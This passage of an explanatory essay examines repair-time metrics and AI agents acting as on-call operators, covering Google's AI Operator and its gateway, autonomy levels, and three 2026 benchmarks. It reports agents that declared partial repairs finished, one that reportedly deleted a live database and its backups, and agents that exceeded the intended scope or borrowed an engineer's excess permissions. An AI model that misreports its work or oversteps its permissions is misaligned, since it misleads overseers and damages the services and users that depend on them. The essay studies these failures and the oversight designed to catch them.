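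Averaging over incidents also understates what customers go through, because longer outages affect more of them. In Brooker's example, engineers who count each outage once get an average of just over an hour. But a customer who arrives at a random moment during an outage will on average find one that lasts about six hours in total, with three still to go. Both figures are correct, but the second is an average over customers.

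An incident's length isn't a good guide to its harm either. Nash found almost no relationship between how long incidents lasted and how severe the companies had rated them. One 116-hour incident involved only updating some logs.

Successful automation can even raise the average repair time. Suppose a service has 90 simple incidents of ten minutes each and ten difficult ones of five hours each, for an average of 39 minutes. If a program then prevents all the simple ones, the average rises to 300 minutes, while total downtime falls from 3,900 minutes to 3,000. Forrester's *Beware The Automation Paradox* quotes a software executive who had seen repair times go up as customers became more sophisticated. This is one anecdote, but it is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument, because the incidents that remain are the ones nobody could automate.

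People still use the measure despite this. In a podcast Google (2026) recorded at an SRE conference, two guests complained that a keynote speaker had just brought it back. Some companies have enough incidents to learn more from their records, and O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes how Microsoft's cloud division uses such data to decide where to invest. Nash recommends counting other things, such as how many teams an incident drew in, how many people read the analysis afterwards, and how many near misses staff caught in time. These figures better reflect how an organization copes, but Nash concedes that there is no data yet to prove that companies do better when they collect them.

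A team can test whether a tool speeds up repairs, including an AI tool advertised as doing so, by staging the same fault repeatedly with and without the tool. This avoids most of the noise. If repair times for that fault vary by about 30% around their mean, the same formula gives roughly 130 trials of each kind instead of 6,000. The result applies only to that fault, so the team should choose one that has caused it problems before.

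## AI agents as on-call operators

The controllers behind those outages could only follow rules that engineers had written. An AI agent can read the logs of an unfamiliar failure, form a theory about the cause and choose a repair, so it can respond where a fixed program would have to call a person. It can also choose a repair that does more damage than the fault. Google therefore lets an agent propose a response but has a separate program decide whether to carry it out.

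### From an alert to an action at Google

Suppose an alert reports that requests to a service are failing in one data center. In the design that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, the response has six steps.

1. Read-only agents spend about two minutes searching monitoring data, logs, recent changes and similar past incidents, and attach what they find to the alert.
2. AI Operator, the agent that acts as first responder, tests several theories in parallel. Examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents guide its search.
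3. It proposes a mitigation, such as "draining" the data center, which sends users' requests elsewhere. If it can't find a cause, or the case is outside its permitted scope, it hands the incident to an engineer along with everything it has tried.
4. The proposal goes to a gateway called Actus, which turns it into a precise plan. The gateway performs a dry run, which predicts the effect without changing anything. It confirms that the action relates to an open incident, looks for other actions in progress that might conflict with it, and assesses the risk.
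5. The gateway carries out the action, asks an engineer to approve it, or refuses.
6. The gateway checks whether the action took effect. AI Operator waits for a set time and stops if the alert has cleared. Otherwise it investigates again.

The gateway applies fixed rules, so a persuasive but mistaken argument from the agent can't change the result. Before a drain, for example, it checks that the remaining data centers have enough capacity, whether the request came from an agent or a person. Agents also have their own identities and no standing access to live systems, so they can't use an engineer's excess permissions as Kiro did at Amazon.

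These checks are better at showing that an action is safe than that it will help. An agent could restart the wrong service and still pass all of them, because the dry run would succeed, the incident would be open and nothing else would conflict. The gateway also depends on accurate data. In Google's 2020 login outage, a faulty usage report led to the cut in capacity that caused the outage, and a check that relied on the same report would have approved the cut.

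The risk assessment covers releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day and the state of the service's error budget. A drain that is harmless at night may overload the remaining data centers at the busiest hour. The error budget is harder to interpret. When little of it remains, a mistaken repair could use it up, but so could the outage itself if the repair is slow. Google gives no formula for weighing these risks against each other.

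Whether an agent should act without waiting for an engineer's review depends on how much damage a wrong action could do, as well as how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a review takes five minutes and catches every bad action. Acting immediately saves those five minutes. If 1 action in 20 is wrong and a wrong one adds an hour of outage, acting immediately also adds an average of three minutes, so the agent should go ahead. If a wrong action adds ten hours, the average added delay is 30 minutes and the agent should wait. The agent's error rate is the same in both cases, so limiting the damage an action can do may justify more autonomy than a better model would.

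Engineers can also press a "Red Button" that pauses all agent actions in progress, blocks new ones, or withdraws the agents' authority to act without approval. OpenAI was still building a comparable tool for its evaluations after the Hugging Face break-in. Pausing a change halfway may leave a service worse off than if the change had finished or never started, so Google would need to test the button on half-finished actions to know what it does.

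### Levels of autonomy

Google describes how much an agent may do on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Level | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Monitors the service | Investigate, choose a mitigation and carry it out |
| 1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests causes | Choose a mitigation and carry it out |
| 2, partial | Also proposes a mitigation and carries it out once approved | Approve or reject each action |
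| 3, high | Also acts without approval in specific, well-defined cases | Handle unfamiliar incidents |
| 4, full | Also plans several steps, changes course when they fail, and continues until the service is stable | Take no part in the response |

AI Operator currently works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents. An agent moves up a level separately for each kind of incident, and only after it has repeatedly matched answers that human experts verified.

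An agent's autonomy level can also drop automatically. When an agent requests a level 3 action and the gateway detects high risk or something unusual in the live system, the gateway lowers the request to level 2 and sends it to an engineer. This keeps agents from acting alone in conditions that differ from those where they earned their autonomy. But a large outage makes the whole system look unusual, so many requests could reach the same few engineers when they are busiest.

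The engineers may then approve proposals too readily. Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this figure with approval fatigue, though it could also mean that most requests are sound. Google could check whether its engineers approve too readily by mixing a few deliberately wrong proposals into drills and counting how many they reject.

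### Google's results and their scope

Google's best evidence concerns level 1, where people still take the action. For some incidents, an AI system gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and suggests how to check it. In A/B tests comparing incidents with and without this help, the system reduced mean time to mitigation by 10%.

Google also reports a reduction of roughly 44% for incidents that its investigation dashboards support. These dashboards collect relevant evidence on one page and run automated checks, using more than a hundred "troubleshooters" that product teams wrote for their own services.

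The 10% figure is more convincing than the 44%, because a comparison group helps rule out other explanations. Google doesn't say how it arrived at the 44%. The 10% is still uncertain, because repair times vary so much that detecting a change of this size can take thousands of incidents, and Google gives neither the number of incidents nor a margin of error. The supported incidents may also be easier than average, since a team can write a troubleshooter only for a fault it knows how to look for.

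AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Google has published neither its success rate nor its effect on repair times. Its use at level 3 therefore shows only that Google trusts it with minor incidents.

Another Google system, Detectr, looks for failures that ordinary monitoring misses. It groups complaints from social media, support requests and forums, and reports a possible outage when many users describe the same problem. Google says it has reduced the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total. A system like this could reveal the online shop's double charges.

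### Three benchmarks for repairing live systems

Benchmarks show in more detail what agents can do, because researchers know which fault they planted. Three benchmarks from 2026 run real programs on Kubernetes and let agents change them. The best scores on them are 78.5%, about 64% and 41.3 out of 100, but the scores measure different things.

| | SREGym | Incident-Arena | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
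| Work | 90 problems, one at a time | 20 incidents, one at a time; 12 combine several faults | About 60 faults in an hour, with up to 11 active at once |
| Time limit | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 4 to 12 minutes per fault |
| What earns credit | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | The system stays healthy, the repair lasts, and the agent changed nothing off limits | One third each for linking alerts to a fault, finding its cause and repairing it |
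| Best result | 78.5% of repairs | 64.3% of runs | 41.3 out of 100 |

#### SREGym

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents, with three runs on each problem. Stratus, an agent built for operations work and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a success rate of 78.5%. It can undo a failed change and try another. Its success rate fell to 61.1% when the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances of the kind that occur constantly in real data centers.

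Agents that misdiagnosed a fault still repaired the system 22% to 62% of the time, either by recognizing a familiar symptom or by trying again when the failure continued. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 most often got both the diagnosis and the repair right, in 60.7% of runs without disturbances, compared with 53.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4 and 27.4% for Stratus with the weaker Kimi K2.5.

Agents tended to pursue the first plausible abnormality they found. Some found evidence of the real fault but put it aside because it didn't fit the unrelated disturbance they were investigating. In a problem with intermittent disk errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

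Most of the problems involve familiar kinds of fault, but 13 involve failures that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as hardware errors and self-sustaining overloads. On these 13, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 11 of 39 runs (28.2%) without disturbances and 19 of 39 (48.7%) with them. There is no obvious reason why disturbances should help, and the number of runs is small, so these results are uncertain.

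#### Incident-Arena

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a stricter definition of success. It planted faults in an online shop, a business management program and a workplace chat system. After the agent finishes, the benchmark keeps sending traffic for three minutes and measures errors and delays. It also restarts the affected program or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent preserved protected data and made only permitted changes. A run passes only if it meets all these conditions.

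The researchers ran ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, 3,000 runs in total. The best configuration was GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest setting. Its score is 64.3% in the abstract, but 60% and 65% in other parts of the paper. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. The other seven passed between 26% and 39%: Claude Opus 5, three more OpenAI models (GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra), Muse Spark 1.3, Grok 4.7 and GLM-5.3. The ranking of the leaders is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks. The 95% intervals are 43% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra and 39% to 69% for Opus 5.5.

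Agents often failed even after finding the right repair. They typically took their first correct action after 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. About half of the rest failed because the system hadn't recovered when the agent declared the job finished. For example, a queue might still be full, or the agent might not have removed duplicate records left by the fault. Most of the others failed because of something else the agent did, such as raising an already correct setting beyond its safe limit.

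Agents that made no more changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. This doesn't prove that stopping would have helped the second group, since an agent may keep working because it sees that something is still wrong. But Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern within individual tasks, where agents that finished quickly usually did better than slow ones, so differences in task difficulty alone don't explain the pattern.

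Agents also declared partial repairs complete. On the tasks with several faults, they made only some of the necessary changes in 595 runs, and in 549 of these they reported that they had finished. Between the lowest and highest reasoning effort settings, the cost per run more than doubled, but the average pass rate for eight models rose only from 39.2% to 43.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

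A separate experiment shows that an agent can check its repair in good faith and still be wrong. The researchers changed one task so that an outside program restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported success after testing the database in the brief moment before the fault returned. AI Operator could make the same mistake if it stops when an alert clears. A second check after a restart or a few minutes of normal traffic would help prevent this.

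#### SRE-Marathon

On-call engineers rarely get one clearly described problem at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts new faults at an increasing rate over an hour and never tells the agent when one begins. Some faults are plausible code changes that pass the usual tests. The agent wakes every two minutes, reads the accumulated alerts and its own notes, and has 110 seconds to act.

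The researchers compared ten methods, nine of which use a language model. They ran each of the nine on two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Keep-agent on Kimi K2.5 scored highest, at 41.3. Keep-agent uses fixed rules to group the alerts and calls the model only once each time it wakes. A runbook of fixed rules with no language model came second, at 33.5. Claude Code and Codex, running on the same two models, scored between 8.1 and 20.4.

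Keep-agent linked 77.5% of the faults to the right alerts and found the cause of 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%, so its score of 41.3 is not the percentage of faults it resolved. No method repaired more than 2.4%, and some left users worse off than if nobody had responded. One method, which planned its repairs from a single reading of the monitoring data, increased slow or failed traffic by about half when run with Kimi K2.5.

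Malesevic and Heiser set out Google's principles for adopting agents, one of which is that an agent need not replace conventional automation that already handles a task well. The strong result for fixed rules supports this principle.

#### Why the scores differ

Time limits account for much of the low repair rate on SRE-Marathon. The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes and gives no credit for repairs after that. Methods that detected many faults typically took about 2.5 to 3 minutes to report one, which leaves little more than a minute to diagnose and repair the shortest faults. In one run, Claude Code tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It then ordered the correct rollback about two minutes before the fault was due to disappear, too late for the rollback to take effect.

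The number of simultaneous faults probably also matters. A simple agent on Kimi K2.5 scored 38.9 with five faults, 34.8 with ten and 25.4 with about sixty. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so this isn't a clean test of workload. The researchers chose a rate of sixty faults an hour, far more than most teams ever face, to put agents under stress.

No combination of agent and model was run on all three tests, but Kimi K2.5 was used in two of them. It repaired about 40% of SREGym's problems when running Stratus, and at most 2.3% of the faults on SRE-Marathon with any method. Since the model was the same, this difference must come mostly from the test and the surrounding software.

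Agents' scores also depend on how a benchmark defines success. In 1,236 of Incident-Arena's 3,000 runs, the agent passed only one of two tests: whether the system was healthy, and whether the repair was safe and durable. A benchmark with only one of those tests would have reported higher scores. Checking only whether the alert has stopped is an even weaker test. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that keeps restarting parts of the system can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in an older benchmark by stopping the alert without fixing the fault.

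### Unsafe repairs

An agent can identify what is broken and still choose the wrong remedy. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan et al., 2026) tested models on records of 302 staged incidents in a demonstration shop, asking them to identify the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose an action and its target. The strongest setups, which let models from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families retrieve relevant reference material, identified the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. But even when they got both the service and the fault type right, they chose an invalid action 39.5% to 62% of the time.

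For example, a service may fail because it can't look up another service's address. Someone then has to repair the lookup. Restarting the failed service is a natural response, but it still won't be able to find the address.

In about 30% of the invalid plans, the action was plausible but the plan was incomplete or incorrectly structured. No model produced a valid plan for an address lookup fault, which suggests that the strict format was partly responsible. The researchers also ran one model's plans on a live system, but they counted a recovery only if the plan had already met their written definition of a valid plan, so the test can't show how many invalid plans would have worked. However, a real gateway would also reject an incomplete plan, and the agent would lose time correcting it.

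Vague instructions are also dangerous. In a 2026 incident at PocketOS, an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted car rental businesses that depended on them. Ji and colleagues studied this kind of error with 69 routine tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a program. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, from one that named the exact target to ones that said something like "the old one". The agents could act without asking for approval.

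When agents acted, they went beyond what the user had intended in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but the correct range for all runs is 27% to 46.3%, because agents often took no action. The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and the first two are small models. Three quarters of the instructions left the target at least somewhat unclear, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents go too far on clear instructions.

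The share of agents' actions that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly to 8.6% when it was vaguest. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared live system (64%) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They exceeded the permitted scope most often on the controls an on-call engineer uses, in 59.8% of runs that involved deployment and traffic and 77.2% of runs that involved infrastructure, capacity and monitoring.

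The software around a model also affects whether it asks for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in its developer's own program, but in only 10.5% of runs in another. So an organization can reduce guessing by giving agents an easy way to ask, as well as by naming the target. But during an incident, the target may not be known yet, and finding it is part of the agent's job.

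Experienced people are much better than AI agents at some of this work. Fu and colleagues cite *DBA-Bench*, a test with 106 faults and other problems in PostgreSQL databases under realistic load. Human database administrators safely repaired 99 of the 106 (93.4%), while the best of eight automated systems repaired 19 (17.9%). Two of the eight were specialized database agents running on GPT-5.5, an older model than the leaders on Incident-Arena, so the gap may have narrowed since. *DBA-Bench* requires the database to recover within safety limits, which is harder than explaining the fault. *DiagDBench* (2026), a later benchmark with 454 expert-annotated test cases, also found persistent limitations in database agents.

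Google's gateway would probably prevent some of these errors. A dry run can reveal that a command affects 200 machines when the incident involves one, and a cap on each type of action can limit the damage from a mistaken deletion. The gateway would help less with a harmless but useless restart, or with a repair that fails an hour later. In those cases, the organization depends on the agent or an engineer to notice that the service hasn't recovered.

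### Whether engineers should keep their manual skills

As agents take over routine repairs, engineers get less practice. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They want engineers to design the limits on agents, prepare the verified examples used to test them, and oversee the agents' behavior. This conflicts with Bainbridge's argument that people lose the skills they don't use and then need them in the hardest emergencies.

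Google's case is reasonable, since its services are too large for people to run by hand and an engineer who repairs a simple fault for practice may keep users waiting. Practice on simple faults may also prepare engineers poorly for unfamiliar ones. Bainbridge herself recommended teaching general strategies for extreme situations. Designing limits for agents could also teach engineers more about the system than repeating the same restart.

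Google's design still relies on people who can handle incidents. AI Operator passes them the cases it can't solve, and the gateway sends them the riskiest actions to approve. The design's verified examples also come from engineers' responses to real incidents. If agents handle most incidents, fewer people will know what a good response looks like. Google also requires its emergency plans to allow for the AI failing and its agents to have automated or manual backups, but a manual backup is of little use if nobody has practiced it.

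The disagreement is partly about which skills matter. Engineers can easily relearn the command that drains a data center, but it is harder to relearn how to decide whether to drain it when the graphs conflict. They may lose that ability without noticing, because they will still approve plausible proposals every day. Neither Google's argument nor Bainbridge's is based on measurements of engineers who work with AI agents.

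A company could measure this without slowing repairs much. Suppose agents handle 1,000 minor incidents a year for a team of ten engineers. If people took one in ten, each engineer would handle ten a year. If each incident took a person 20 minutes longer than an agent, repairs would take about 33 more hours a year in total, all on minor incidents. The company could have half of the engineers handle incidents this way and then give everyone the same staged outage with the agents switched off. If both groups did equally well, Google's position would look stronger. With only ten engineers, though, the test would detect only a large difference, so several teams would have to take part.

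### Whether rollback still works when agents write the code

Rollback is a standard mitigation because it can work before anyone understands the fault, but Google expects it to become riskier as agents write more code. Its engineering teams aim to produce four times as many changes, and by the time someone notices a fault, dozens of other changes may have followed the faulty one. Rolling back removes those changes too, including security patches and fixes for other bugs. Google calls this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed code change).

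The risk grows with the number of changes that a rollback would remove. Suppose 2% of changes are unsafe to remove. If ten other changes have followed the faulty one, the chance that at least one of them is unsafe to remove is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. With forty, it is 55%. Real changes also depend on one another, so removing them may break something even if each one seemed dispensable.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose several remedies. Developers can put new code behind a feature flag, a setting that turns the code on or off without a new release, so engineers can disable only the faulty part. Agents can write and release a small correction, known as "fixing forward". Automated tests of the live system can check each release as it spreads and catch a fault before many other changes are made on top of it. To prevent more faults, Google wants the agent that writes the code kept strictly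 separate from the one that designs the tests or reviews the result. People would review designs and policies, since they can't keep up with every line of code.

Feature flags are probably the best direct substitute for rollback, but they work only if a developer has already put the faulty code behind one. Changing a flag is also a configuration change, which is a common trigger of outages. A flag changed everywhere at once could do as much damage as the faulty data did in Google's June 2025 outage, while changing it gradually gives up some of the speed that makes flags useful in an emergency.

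Fixing forward is riskier because it usually requires a correct diagnosis and puts new code into a system that is already failing. Agents can write a fix quickly, but the benchmarks suggest that they often misjudge whether it is complete. A model that fixes its own faulty code may also repeat its mistake. The separate testing agent should reduce this risk, but less if it runs on the same model.

Catching faults earlier is a more direct way to limit how many changes a rollback removes. That number is roughly the rate of change multiplied by the time it takes to notice the fault. If a team makes four times as many changes but notices faults in a quarter of the time, a rollback removes no more changes than before. Faults that take days to appear would still be a problem, as would changes to stored data that an older version can't read. In those cases, engineers need to know before an incident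 whether a rollback is still possible, and they can find out by trying one in a drill.
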